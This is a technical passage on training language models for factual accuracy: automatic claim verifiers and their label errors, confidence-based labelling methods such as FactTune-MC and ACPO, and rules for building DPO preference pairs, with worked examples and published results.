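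The faster scorer, VeriFastScore, is more reliable for comparing language models than for scoring single responses. Its average scores for a dozen models had a correlation of 0.94 with VeriScore's, but for single responses the correlation was 0.80. GPT-4o, prompted with three examples to do the same job, reached only 0.33. VeriFastScore gave the same label to 66% of VeriScore's claims and the opposite label to 18%, and it missed 15%.

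A correlation can be translated into agreement on pairs. If the two scores followed a bivariate normal distribution with correlation $r$, the chance that they would put two random responses in the same order would be

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

For $r = 0.80$ this is about 80%. Ten answers by one model to one prompt are more alike than random responses, so agreement on real training pairs is probably lower. Agreement with VeriScore also doesn't guarantee a correct label. In a manual check of 401 claims from 21 responses, 8.5% of VeriFastScore's labels were wrong, and three quarters of those errors were claims it wrongly accepted. It also left out claims in 29% of the responses, and in half of those it extracted claims only from the last few sentences.

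### When missing evidence counts as falsehood

A verifier can check a claim only against the text that the search returned. Song and colleagues began with three verdicts (supported, contradicted and inconclusive), but contradictions were so rare that they merged the last two into "unsupported". Training on preference pairs built from these labels therefore mostly penalises responses for claims that the retrieved text doesn't contradict.

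FActScore's labels are more informative for biographies checked against Wikipedia, though that is a narrow domain. Min and colleagues checked 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims and found that a sentence in Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. Another seven were missing from pages that should have mentioned them, such as a film credit that appeared on neither the actor's page nor the film's. Five were subjective, and three were annotator mistakes.

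Verifiers that search the open web tend to find support for plain encyclopedic statements, which some snippet is likely to repeat, but not for claims that connect two things. Song and colleagues' verifier rejected a statement that the Japanese knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, because no snippet mentioned stuffed tigers and the era together. Such claims are common outside biographies. In GPT-4's answers to requests for simple explanations, claims averaged 12 words, compared with 7 in the biographies that Min and colleagues studied.

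Extraction can also distort a sentence that was accurate. Rajendhran and colleagues found a response that described a rainforest's unpredictable weather as a challenge that can bring sudden rainstorms. VeriScore extracted from it the claim that navigating a rainforest can lead to sudden rainstorms, and rejected that claim.

Amatya and colleagues measured how often VeriScore's verdicts are wrong. Two team members independently labelled 300 claims, 50 from each of six models, without seeing the automatic labels. They used the same kind of evidence as the program, up to ten search results per claim. Where the annotators agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. The annotators agreed on just 78% of claims, and they judged 24 of the 300 not to be claims. Song and colleagues had found somewhat better agreement, with three annotators unanimous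 on 82% of 50 claims.

The 65% overstates how often a rejected claim is false. Amatya and colleagues counted a rejection as correct if the evidence did not settle the claim, so the 65% includes true claims for which the search found no evidence. The remaining 35% are claims that VeriScore rejected even though both annotators judged that the search results supported them.

The choice of evidence matters at least as much. Amatya and colleagues checked the same biography claims with the same verifier, but replaced web search results with passages from the subject's Wikipedia article. The untrained model's precision fell from 0.351 to 0.140, and every other model that wrote at length lost about 20 points. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that the web had supported, while the web supported nearly everything that Wikipedia did. The extra rejections therefore mostly reflect what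 the article left out or the passage search missed. The order of the models also changed. FLAME, which used FActScore-style labels for DPO, and the method of Chen and colleagues both moved from below the untrained model to above it, though only the second difference was statistically significant.

### What label errors do to a ranking

A strict verifier need not produce a bad ranking, because a preference pair depends only on which response scores higher. If the verifier accepts a supported claim with probability $a$ and an unsupported one with probability $b$, a response whose true share of supported claims is $q$ has an expected score of

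$$aq + b(1-q) = b + (a-b)\,q$$

If $a$ and $b$ are the same for every response and $a$ is larger than $b$, the better response has the higher expected score. But the gap is multiplied by $a-b$, which shrinks it, and the worse response can still score higher by chance.

The audit allows a rough estimate of these probabilities. Out of 100 biography claims by the untrained model, VeriScore accepts 35, of which 34 have support. It rejects 65, of which about 23 have support. The evidence therefore supports 57 claims, and VeriScore accepts 34 of them, so $a$ is about 0.60. It accepts one of the other 43, so $b$ is about 0.02. (The audit covered a balanced sample, and its error rates leave out claims on which the annotators disagreed, so the real values may differ.)

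Suppose two biographies make 20 claims each, with 16 supported in one and 12 in the other. Their true precisions are 0.80 and 0.60, but the verifier's expected scores for them are 0.48 and 0.37. If the verifier's errors are independent, it ranks the less precise biography higher in about 16% of the pairs that don't tie. When the biographies have 16 and 15 supported claims, the share rises to about 40%.

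Random reversals of this kind waste data, but training can still work. If one pair in six has the wrong label, the other five still push the model in the right direction. Errors that depend on the kind of claim are more serious, because more data does not remove them. Suppose one biography explains how events are connected. The evidence supports 90% of its claims, but the verifier accepts only half of those. A rival biography lists dates and places. The evidence supports only 70% of its claims, but the verifier accepts 90% of those. If we ignore unsupported claims that the verifier wrongly accepts, the first biography scores 0.45 and the second 0.63. DPO would then repeatedly favour the less accurate text, and the model would learn to write lists of dates and places.

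The simpler sentences of FactTune-FS fit this pattern but don't prove it. FactTune-MC's sentences also became simpler, although it used no retrieved evidence, so splitting text into claims may be part of the cause.

Accepting false claims, by contrast, rewards falsehoods that resemble the evidence. VeriFastScore's errors often arose when the search results mentioned a similar name, or the right subject at another time or place. A model trained on such labels could learn to make plausible mistakes.

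Leaving unsettled claims out of the count creates its own problems. Of the 320 claims that Song and colleagues had people check, only 176 supported and 9 contradicted claims would remain. Precision would be 95%, leaving very little to separate one response from another. The score would also not penalize claims that nobody can check, so training on it could lead a model to make more of them.

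## Labelling responses by the model's own confidence

Checking claims against retrieved text is slow, and a true claim fails whenever the search misses the evidence. A trainer can skip the search and measure how sure the model itself is of each claim. Averaging over the claims gives the response a score, called a confidence label, that needs no outside evidence. The case for training on such labels has two premises and a conclusion:

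1. Models sometimes state falsehoods although they hold the right answer.
2. A model's confidence in a claim tracks whether the claim is true.
3. Ranking responses by confidence therefore ranks them by truth, and training on that ranking leads the model to say what it already knows.

### Knowing and telling

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, describe the first premise as a gap between "knowing" and "telling". A model may answer a question wrongly on one attempt and correctly on the next, so one wrong answer doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing. The researchers tested Llama-2-7B for this gap in two ways, using five sets of multiple-choice questions. In the first test, the model picked a letter from a list of answers. In the second, it saw one proposed answer at a time and gave the probability that the answer was true, and it was counted correct if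 the right answer received the highest probability.

| Question set | Picks the right answer | Rates the right answer highest | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonSenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 54.3% | 65.0% | 79.8% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 55.0% | 65.4% | 71.7% |
| MMLU (57 academic subjects) | 44.8% | 43.3% | 59.5% |
| MedQA (medical licensing exam) | 30.7% | 29.7% | 52.8% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 25.5% | 32.6% | 51.3% |

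The model judged answers more accurately than it chose them on three of the sets, but slightly less accurately on academic and medical questions. Its answers therefore seem to understate what it has learned about everyday and elementary facts, but this test showed no such gap on specialised material. The evidence is also indirect, because picking a lettered option is a poor proxy for writing a biography.

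The last column, which bears on the second premise, gives the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the model is more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Llama-2's confidence was a good guide to whether its answers were correct on everyday knowledge, but it was almost useless on the medical exam and on questions about misconceptions.

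Tian and colleagues justify this method with earlier findings that large models are well calibrated, but calibration alone is not enough to rank responses. A model that gave every claim a confidence of 60%, and was right 60% of the time, would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence could not be used to rank one response above another. Liu and Wang prefer AUROC to the usual calibration measures for this reason. They derived confidence from the token probabilities of Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, and found an AUROC of 0.69 for claims in biographies, but only 0.59 on LongFact and 0.54 on FactBench, a collection of everyday requests. Qwen3-4B, a 2025 reasoning model, scored between 0.51 and 0.54 on all three. Both models are small, and Zhang and colleagues expect self-evaluation to improve with size.

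If confidence were perfect, the conclusion would follow exactly. Let $p_i$ be the probability that claim $i$ of a response is true. The expected precision of a response with $T$ claims, $S$ of them true, is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{S}{T}\right] = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} p_i$$

so average confidence equals expected precision whenever the model's confidence in each claim equals that claim's chance of being true. Overconfidence that affects all claims alike does little harm, because it leaves the order of the responses intact. Uneven overconfidence does more. Suppose a model is 90% sure of its claims about film roles but right about only 60% of them, and 80% sure of its claims about birthplaces and right about 80%. The labels will then favour biographies full of film roles. Confidence labels also inherit precision's bias towards saying less.

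### Confident misconceptions

Averaging over many samples removes random variation in the model's answers, but it can't remove an error that the model makes consistently. For example, if 18 of 20 sampled answers to "What happens if you cross paths with a black cat?" mention bad luck, labelling by agreement treats bad luck as the correct answer. A response that correctly says nothing in particular happens is then labelled as rejected, and DPO makes it less likely.

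TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite such errors, and Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on it with several kinds of label. Before training, 50.4% of the model's answers were truthful. This fell to 44.5% after training on its own probabilities of "True", and to 44.4% and 44.7% with two labels based on agreement between sampled answers. The share of informative answers rose from 88.2% to between 94.9% and 98.8%, so the model declined to answer less often but gave more false answers. The older Llama-1 became more truthful with all three labels, rising from 30.4% to between 33.3% and 42.9%, but it started much lower. Both results are tentative because there were only 41 training questions.

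Even the best method from Zhang and colleagues, which adds outside supervision, left misconceptions in place. The 100 wrong answers they inspected after training still included the claims that a black cat brings bad luck and that Wakefield's fraudulent paper had confirmed a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. They suspect the pretraining text is to blame. This is a problem for any confidence label, because the model will be confident in a claim that many documents repeat.

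Labels from the model being trained raise a further difficulty, which is that they contain no facts that the model lacks. Training can only make the model state its favourite answer more consistently. Take 100 questions. On 70 of them the model gives the right answer 80% of the time. On the other 30 it gives one particular wrong answer 80% of the time and the right one 15% of the time. It averages 60.5 correct answers:

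$$70 \times 0.80 + 30 \times 0.15 = 60.5$$

If training made the model always give its most common answer, it would get 70 right, which is a real improvement. But it would give the 30 wrong answers every time, so asking again would no longer reveal them. In a second round of labelling, the answers to each question would all agree, so the labels could not separate true from false.

Assigning the labels before training and keeping them unchanged limits this problem, because the model cannot raise its scores by becoming more confident during the run. This doesn't correct any labels that were wrong at the start.

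### FactTune-MC

Tian and colleagues introduced confidence labels for long responses with FactTune-MC (for "model confidence"). It follows the same steps as their retrieval-based version, FactTune-FS, up to the scoring of each claim:

1. GPT-3.5 turns the claim into a question. The wording has to be narrow. "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" might divide a model between "cello" and "basketball" even if it has no doubt about his instrument, so the question should be "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?"
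2. A Llama model answers the question 20 times.
3. A simple program groups the answers, treating two as equal if they contain the same words apart from common ones such as "the".
4. The share of answers in the largest group is the claim's score.

Suppose the 20 answers about Ma's instrument are "cello" 16 times, "violin" 3 times and "flute" once. The largest group holds 16 answers, so the claim that Ma is a cellist scores 16/20, or 0.80. The claim that Ma is a flutist also scores 0.80. Both claims lead to the same question, and the published procedure never compares the claim's own answer with the groups. If $n_g$ is the number of answers in group $g$, the score is

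$$\max_g \frac{n_g}{20}$$

A score that used the group matching the claim would be 0.80 for the cello, 0.15 for the violin and 0.05 for the flute.

FactTune-MC therefore measures how consistently the model answers a question, not whether its answers agree with the response. Two biographies that differ only in "cellist" and "flutist" get equal scores, and the procedure drops ties, so the model never trains on that contrast. The remaining pairs can instead teach the model to write about details on which its answers rarely vary.

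That is still worth something. If the model states each answer as often as it samples it, and its sampling rates are calibrated, a claim about Ma's instrument will be true with probability

$$0.80^2 + 0.15^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.665$$

If the 20 answers to a question split 8, 7 and 5, the same sum is 0.345 and the score is 0.40. So the score correctly ranks the settled question above the unsettled one.

Yes-or-no questions make the problem worse. The examples that Tian and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 for medical claims include a question of the form "Do the signs and symptoms of breast cancer include a lump?" If a response falsely listed hair loss as a symptom, 18 of the 20 answers to the corresponding question might be "no". The false claim would then score 0.90, the share of answers in the largest group, even though those answers contradict it. With only two possible answers, the score also can't fall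 below 0.50.

The published results fit this reading, though they don't prove it. The table gives average counts per response.

| Model | Biographies: correct | Incorrect | Share correct | Medical: correct | Incorrect | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, SFT only | 13.78 | 12.16 | 0.568 | 10.75 | 6.31 | 0.630 |
| Llama-1, FactTune-MC | 10.59 | 2.94 | 0.783 | 12.31 | 6.88 | 0.642 |
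| Llama-2, SFT only | 12.19 | 5.19 | 0.701 | 11.75 | 6.75 | 0.635 |
| Llama-2, FactTune-MC | 11.31 | 2.06 | 0.846 | 11.41 | 4.80 | 0.704 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 19.03 | 6.41 | 0.748 | 9.63 | 5.50 | 0.636 |
| Llama-2-Chat, FactTune-MC | 20.91 | 4.84 | 0.812 | 10.34 | 5.69 | 0.645 |

On biographies, errors fell by 76% for Llama-1 and 60% for Llama-2. The number of correct facts also fell, by 23% and 7%, whereas it had risen with retrieval labels. This is consistent with the models learning to avoid subjects they are uncertain about.

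The medical results are much weaker. Only Llama-2 improved clearly, with 29% fewer errors. Llama-1's errors rose from 6.31 to 6.88 per answer, and its share of correct claims improved by barely a percentage point, only because correct claims rose faster than errors. Llama-2-Chat's errors also rose slightly. These two increases are exceptions to Tian and colleagues' conclusion that training with either kind of label "reliably reduces the number of incorrect facts".

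Tian and colleagues sampled the confidence answers from Llama-1-7B in every experiment, so Llama-2 was trained on labels based on the older model's confidence rather than its own. Llama-2's improvement is therefore less useful as evidence that a model can label its own responses, and more interesting as a case of a weaker model supervising a stronger one.

Tian and colleagues also tested variants of the procedure, using 12 sampled answers per question instead of 20. One variant avoided GPT-3.5 by picking out named entities in the biographies, or noun chunks in the medical answers, and resampling each in place. On biographies, the share of correct claims was 0.693 with entities and 0.840 with full questions. On medical answers, it was 0.673 with either noun chunks or full questions. Another variant replaced the string-matching program with GPT-3.5 as the judge of which answers were equivalent.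 This lowered the share from 0.840 to 0.794 on biographies and from 0.673 to 0.668 on medical answers. The researchers were surprised that GPT-3.5 produced worse labels, since it is better at interpreting text. They suggest that string matching errs consistently in one direction, which leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, while GPT-3.5 errs randomly in both directions, which disrupts the ranking.

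A third change replaced the largest group's share with the entropy of the groups, which is lowest when all the answers agree:

$$H = -\sum_g \frac{n_g}{N} \log \frac{n_g}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of sampled answers. Entropy was worse on biographies (0.810) and better on medical answers (0.711). Like the original score, entropy does not use the claim's own answer.

### Self-Alignment for Factuality

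Zhang and colleagues score the claim itself, so the flutist and cellist claims get different scores. As in FactTune-MC, GPT-3.5 extracts the claims and writes a question for each. The model is then given the question with the claim as a proposed answer, and chooses between "A. True" and "B. False". The claim's score is the probability of "A", and the response's score is the average over its claims.

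The raw probabilities were overconfident, so Zhang and colleagues added a stage called self-knowledge tuning. They took 49,862 questions based on Wikipedia and 32,500 from BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, and sampled 30 answers from the model for each question. A separate language-inference model compared every answer with the known correct one. This produced about 2.5 million examples, each containing a question, a proposed answer and the right verdict, "A" or "B". They kept duplicates so that the examples would reflect how often the model gives each answer.

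The loss compares the probability of the right verdict, $r_+$, with that of the wrong one, $r_-$, for a question $q$ and answer $a$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\log \pi(r_+ \mid q, a) - \log \pi(r_- \mid q, a)\big) = -\log \frac{\pi(r_+ \mid q, a)}{\pi(r_+ \mid q, a) + \pi(r_- \mid q, a)}$$

The loss looks like DPO without a reference model. Its right-hand side is the ordinary loss for a two-way classifier, which is lowest on average when the stated probabilities match the true frequencies. Tuning raised AUROC by 4 to 8 points on all five question sets, though AUROC on TruthfulQA reached only 59%.

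For the preference data, Zhang and colleagues sampled 30 biographies per person and ranked them by score. For Llama-1, they labelled the top 30% as chosen and the rest as rejected, giving up to 9 × 21 = 189 pairs per person. For Llama-2, they split the ranking in half, giving up to 15 × 15 = 225 pairs. They then measured FActScore precision on biographies of 100 other people.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Precision |
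|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1, untrained | 7.70 | 16.92 | 30.7% |
| FactTune-MC, rebuilt | 10.98 | 21.33 | 30.9% |
| Probability of "True" | 6.21 | 13.19 | 31.3% |
| Probability of "True", tuned | 8.54 | 13.49 | 38.3% |
| Llama-2, untrained | 8.84 | 12.65 | 40.5% |
| FactTune-MC, rebuilt | 12.64 | 16.16 | 42.7% |
| Probability of "True" | 8.46 | 11.17 | 42.7% |
| Probability of "True", tuned | 12.12 | 14.44 | 46.5% |

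The tuned version beats FactTune-MC by 7.4 points on Llama-1 and 3.8 on Llama-2. Without tuning, the lead is 0.4 points on Llama-1 and zero on Llama-2, so asking about the claim directly did little or nothing for precision by itself. The advantage came with self-knowledge tuning, which used more than 80,000 questions with externally supplied correct answers. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as relying solely on the model's internal knowledge, which is true of the biographies but not of the self-knowledge tuning that makes the labels effective.

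Tian and colleagues trained FactTune-MC on 296 people and roughly halved Llama-1's error rate on biographies. Zhang and colleagues trained their copy on 50, and they acknowledge that the small number of prompts may explain why it did so much worse. The tuned method raised Llama-2's precision, but it also raised the number of incorrect claims per biography from 12.65 to 14.44. The biographies became longer, and most of the added claims were correct.

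Both methods rely on GPT-3.5 to split the responses into claims and write the questions. This doesn't seem to hurt accuracy. Zhang and colleagues checked 208 claims from 10 biographies and found all of them complete and faithful to the text, though 8 were ambiguous. But it is a problem for anyone who wants confidence labels because they can't send their data to an outside service.

### Agreement between whole responses

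Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization (ACPO) removes the outside model. In *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering*, Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025) estimated that FactTune would need two million calls to GPT-3.5 on their training prompts, while ACPO needs none. ACPO samples 30 responses to a prompt, cuts them into sentences, and treats each sentence as one claim. A small embedding model turns the sentences into vectors, and a clustering program groups nearby ones. Each sentence in a cluster of two or more counts as consistent and adds 1 to its response's score, while each sentence left alone subtracts 1. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one, which gives one pair per prompt.

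The formula is $S - U$, but it uses agreement instead of evidence. Building a pair took 3.3 seconds, compared with about 23 minutes to extract and verify the claims with GPT-4.

The method's speed depends on some crude approximations. A sentence can mix true and false claims, as the opening of the Yo-Yo Ma biography does. Two sentences that differ only in the birth year they give may be close enough to share a cluster, and each would then count as support for the other. The threshold for agreement is also low, since one matching sentence anywhere in 30 responses is enough. But when Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues required three matching sentences instead of two, precision on biographies fell from 51.8% to 50.4%, and the biographies became shorter.

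They trained two models on 2,097 LongFact prompts and compared ACPO with FactAlign, which uses retrieved evidence and KTO. The headline result is an average lead of 1.95 points in precision over FactAlign. That comparison mixes decoding settings, because ACPO always picked the most probable next word while the other models sampled with some randomness. With the same setting for all, the lead is 1.2 points:

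| | Llama-3-8B: LongFact | Biographies | Phi-3-mini: LongFact | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 79.5% (122) | 55.3% (61) | 79.8% (91) | 42.9% (85) |
| FactAlign | 83.1% (118) | 57.6% (58) | 82.6% (112) | 48.4% (97) |
| ACPO | 82.1% (144) | 58.0% (68) | 84.6% (71) | 51.8% (67) |

The number in brackets is the average number of claims per response. All of ACPO's lead comes from Phi-3-mini, where its responses are much shorter than FactAlign's. On Llama-3, the two methods have about the same precision, and ACPO's responses are longer.

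Precision and the number of claims together give a rough count of the supported and unsupported claims in each biography. Phi-3-mini went from about 37 supported and 49 unsupported claims to 35 and 32, so it mostly dropped errors. Llama-3 went from 34 and 27 to 39 and 29, so it added correct claims without reducing its errors. Brevity alone doesn't explain Phi-3-mini's improvement. When Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues marked the shortest response as chosen, the model wrote only about 11 claims per biography, and its precision stayed at 42.8%.

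Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues also tried a second round, in which the trained Phi-3-mini produced and labelled new responses. On biographies, the model became more consistent but less accurate, with its average agreement score rising from 1.27 to 2.30 and its precision falling from 51.8% to 48.2%. They attribute the drop in precision to overfitting, since the first round had already passed over the training pairs 25 times. Precision could also have fallen because each round of self-labelling reinforced the errors of the one before, and a single experiment can't separate the two explanations.

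### Training the confidence itself

Liu and Wang (2026) use retrieved evidence to decide whether the model's confidence was justified, rather than using that confidence to decide which claims are true. They then train on preferences between levels of confidence.

The model first reasons about the question, then lists its claims with a confidence from 0 to 1 for each. VeriScore checks the claims. Where the stated confidence doesn't match the verdict, Llama-3.3-70B rewrites the numbers and the reasoning about uncertainty but leaves the claims unchanged. It gives supported claims more than 0.8, unsettled ones about 0.5 and unsupported ones close to 0. The corrected text becomes the chosen response and the original becomes the rejected one. Because both contain the same claims, the pair teaches the model about its confidence, not about which facts to mention.

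For Llama-3.1-8B, this stage raised AUROC on FactBench from 0.605 to 0.648. It also raised the share of supported claims from 78.1% to 82.5% on FactBench and from 49.2% to 64.7% on biographies, although the preference pairs did not rank one claim above another. Perhaps learning to assess its confidence leads the model to list fewer doubtful claims. A later stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards correct claims and does not target the confidence numbers, raised these shares to 84.4% and 65.9%. The user can then set a confidence threshold and discard any claim below it. Luo and colleagues also take reliability labels from VeriScore, but they train by imitation and distillation, without preference pairs.

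Liu and Wang tried the obvious shortcut of rewarding correct claims and accurate confidence at the same time. With $z$ equal to 1 for a correct claim and 0 for an incorrect one, $p$ the stated confidence and $\epsilon$ the fixed charge per claim, each claim earned

$$z + \big(1 - (z - p)^2\big) - \epsilon$$

In principle, the middle term rewards honesty, because the expected reward for a claim with a 70% chance of being correct is highest when the model gives a confidence of 0.7. But correct claims came to dominate as training went on, so high confidence was usually rewarded. About 95% of the model's confidence scores ended up above 0.9, whether the claims were true or not. The best AUROC from joint training was 0.621, even with the reward reweighted to offset the imbalance.

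## Turning scores into preference pairs

Once every sampled response has a score, the trainer has to choose which ones to pair. DPO uses only which response in a pair scored higher, so a pair with scores of 0.81 and 0.80 counts as much in its loss as a pair with scores of 0.90 and 0.20.

### One prompt, four responses

Suppose a model writes four biographies of Yo-Yo Ma. A verifier counts the supported claims in each one, and a judge model rates its general quality from 1 to 5.

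| Response | Supported claims | Precision | Words | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 of 10 | 0.90 | 80 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 16 of 20 | 0.80 | 150 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 13 of 20 | 0.65 | 160 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 8 of 20 | 0.40 | 155 | 3.8 |

Tian and colleagues use every pair except ties. Other trainers keep only pairs with a minimum gap between the scores, or set the best response against the worst. With a minimum gap of 0.2, the three rules give these training sets:

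| Rule | Pairs (chosen > rejected) | Net push on 1, 2, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1>2, 1>3, 1>4, 2>3, 2>4, 3>4 | +3, +1, −1, −3 |
| Gap of at least 0.2 | 1>3, 1>4, 2>4, 3>4 | +2, +1, 0, −3 |
| Best against worst | 1>4 | +1, 0, 0, −1 |

The last column shows the number of times a response is chosen minus the number of times it is rejected. Every pair has the same weight at the start of DPO, so this number gives the direction and relative size of the first push on each response. Using all pairs spreads the push over the whole ranking. Pairing only the best response with the worst leaves out the middle of the ranking. Under the gap rule, Response 3 is chosen in one pair and rejected in another, so the two pushes on it cancel out.

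Forming more pairs from the same responses adds no new evidence. Ten responses yield up to 45 pairs but only ten scores, and if the verifier badly misscores one response, the error can affect nine pairs. Prompts with more pairs also count more in training. Tian and colleagues sampled fewer responses per medical question than per biography to keep the number of pairs similar across the two datasets.

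### Samples, gaps and wrong labels

Sampling more responses gives the verifier more to check, but it widens the gap between the best and worst scores. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected gap is 2.1 standard deviations with four samples, 3.1 with ten and 4.1 with thirty.

A wider gap makes the label more reliable. Let $g$ be the gap between two verifier scores in standard deviations, and $r$ the correlation between the verifier's scores and the truth. If both are normally distributed and the verifier's errors are independent, the chance that the pair is in the right order is

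$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r\,g}{\sqrt{2(1-r^2)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compares a ranking of responses by the number of errors its verifier found with a ranking based on human annotation. The Kendall correlation, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was 0.34. Ignoring ties, the verifier therefore agreed with people on 67% of pairs, which gives an estimate of about 0.51 for $r$. With that value, pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one gives the right order about 80% of the time with four samples and nearly 90% with ten. Responses to a single prompt are more alike than the responses in this test, so labels in practice are probably less accurate.

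The formula assumes that errors are random. If the verifier has a systematic bias, for example towards lists of dates, the widest score gaps will often reflect that bias, and choosing pairs with those gaps will strengthen it.

A fixed minimum gap also requires a difference of more claims when responses are longer. A gap of 0.2 is four claims in a response of twenty, but one claim in a response of five. A gap rule also drops any prompt on which the model's responses are all about equally accurate, even if they are all bad.

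Lin and colleagues compared three selection rules on Llama-2-70B, with four responses per prompt. They mixed the resulting pairs with helpfulness data and trained every run for the same number of steps. The win rate is the share of general instructions on which a judge preferred the model to one trained on the helpfulness data alone.

| Rule | Pairs | FActScore on biographies | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
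| Most factual against least factual | 3,315 | 44.9 | 51.7% |
| All pairs with a gap of at least 0.2 | 5,126 | 45.0 | 50.7% |
| Best against worst on a combined score | 6,340 | 45.1 | 50.1% |

The combined score was the quality rating plus five times the precision. Adding factuality pairs raised FActScore by 2.6 points, from 42.3, and nearly doubling the number of pairs raised it by another 0.2. Lin and colleagues called the differences in factuality trivial and kept the smallest set. The test covered only one model and one mixture of data, but it gives little reason to extract more pairs from the same responses.

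### Length and quality

Deleting false claims makes a response more precise and usually shorter, so the chosen response in a factuality pair tends to be the shorter one. In the example, the chosen response is shorter in five of the six pairs. DPO can then lower its loss by making the model write less, whether or not what remains is true.

Chen and colleagues guard against this when they build pairs. They sample ten responses to each prompt and consider only pairs whose precision differs by more than 0.1 and whose lengths differ by at most 10%:

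$$\left|1 - \frac{l_c}{l_r}\right| \le 0.1$$

Here $l_c$ and $l_r$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses. They take the qualifying pair with the widest gap in precision. In the example, that pair is 2>4. Response 1 is the most precise, but it is about half as long as the others, so it cannot appear in any pair.

Chen and colleagues built 3,700 pairs from about 4,000 prompts. They first used SFT to train Llama-3.1-8B on its most precise responses to other prompts, then trained it on the pairs with DPO. Averaged over six benchmarks, DPO raised precision from 55.9% to 67.8%. It also raised the number of supported claims per response from 17.5 to 25.7, so the model had not simply learned to be brief. But a judge preferred its answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time, down from 51.0% before DPO.

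Lin and colleagues control for quality by discarding a factuality pair if its two quality ratings differ by more than 0.5 in either direction, so that the label mostly reflects factuality. The combined-score rule has no such filter, also gives at most one pair per prompt, and produced 6,340 pairs, so the filter probably removed close to half of the candidates. In the example, the filter would discard 1>4, whose quality ratings are 0.8 apart, and the prompt would contribute no pair, although 2>4 would have passed. Chen and colleagues waste fewer prompts by searching all the pairs for one that meets the conditions.

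### When better examples make a worse model

All these rules rank responses that the model itself wrote. It seems that taking the chosen response from a more accurate source could work better. Lin and colleagues tried this with Llama-2-7B in a pilot study on biographies.

Lin and colleagues had the model write ten biographies of each of 495 people from memory, and ten more with retrieved Wikipedia passages in the prompt. As expected, the biographies written with retrieval were more accurate. They then used both sets of biographies for training and tested the models, without retrieval, on 183 other people.

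| Model | Imitated or chosen | Rejected | FActScore | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | – | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Untrained, with retrieval | – | – | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT | Own | – | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT | Retrieval-written | – | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO | Own, higher FActScore | Own, lower FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO | Retrieval-written | Own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

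DPO on the model's own biographies, again using every pair except ties, raised FActScore from 37.9 to 41.6. When the chosen biographies were written with retrieval, DPO lowered FActScore from 35.7 to 23.5, far below the untrained model's score.

Lin and colleagues think the likely cause is that the retrieved passages contain facts the model has not learned. Suppose the chosen biography names the year an obscure painter moved to Lyon. Raising the probability of that sentence makes the model more likely to name a year when it writes about new subjects, but provides no information about when other painters moved.

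The counts fit this explanation. The retrieval-trained model made almost as many correct claims as before DPO, but 11 more incorrect ones. Its biographies averaged about 48 claims, while the ones it was trained to prefer averaged 34 or 35. It had learned to make more claims than its examples contained, without the passages that had supported those examples.

However, the pilot doesn't isolate the cause. The two responses in each pair came from different prompts, so they may also have differed in style, and DPO could have exaggerated any difference. A cleaner test would use retrieval to write all the biographies, then compare those of people the model knows well with those of people it doesn't.

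### Evidence on unfamiliar facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the idea with short factual questions and Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the model each question many times with different example prompts, and called a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different proportions of unknown facts.

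The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. As it did learn them, it got more of the test questions wrong. A linear formula fits the results well ($R^2 = 0.86$):

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

$N$ is the size of the training set, and the other two counts are the known and unknown examples the model has learned so far. Learning an unknown fact thus does slightly more harm than learning a known one does good. After long training on unknown facts alone, the model correctly answered only 55.8% of the questions it had reliably answered correctly before fine-tuning. It answered 95.6% of them correctly if training stopped early, when accuracy on separate development questions peaked. With early stopping, unknown facts did almost no harm because the model had learned few of them.

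The best facts to train on were those the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Training only on these gave 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% for training only on facts it always got right. This may help explain why pairs of the model's own responses work, since a pair in which one response gets a fact right and the other gets it wrong involves a fact of this kind.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a mechanism. If a model cannot connect an unfamiliar question with its answer, it can still lower its training loss by learning the kind of answer that such questions get. The best single guess is the distribution of answers $P$ that minimises the total loss over the unfamiliar examples:

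$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i)$$

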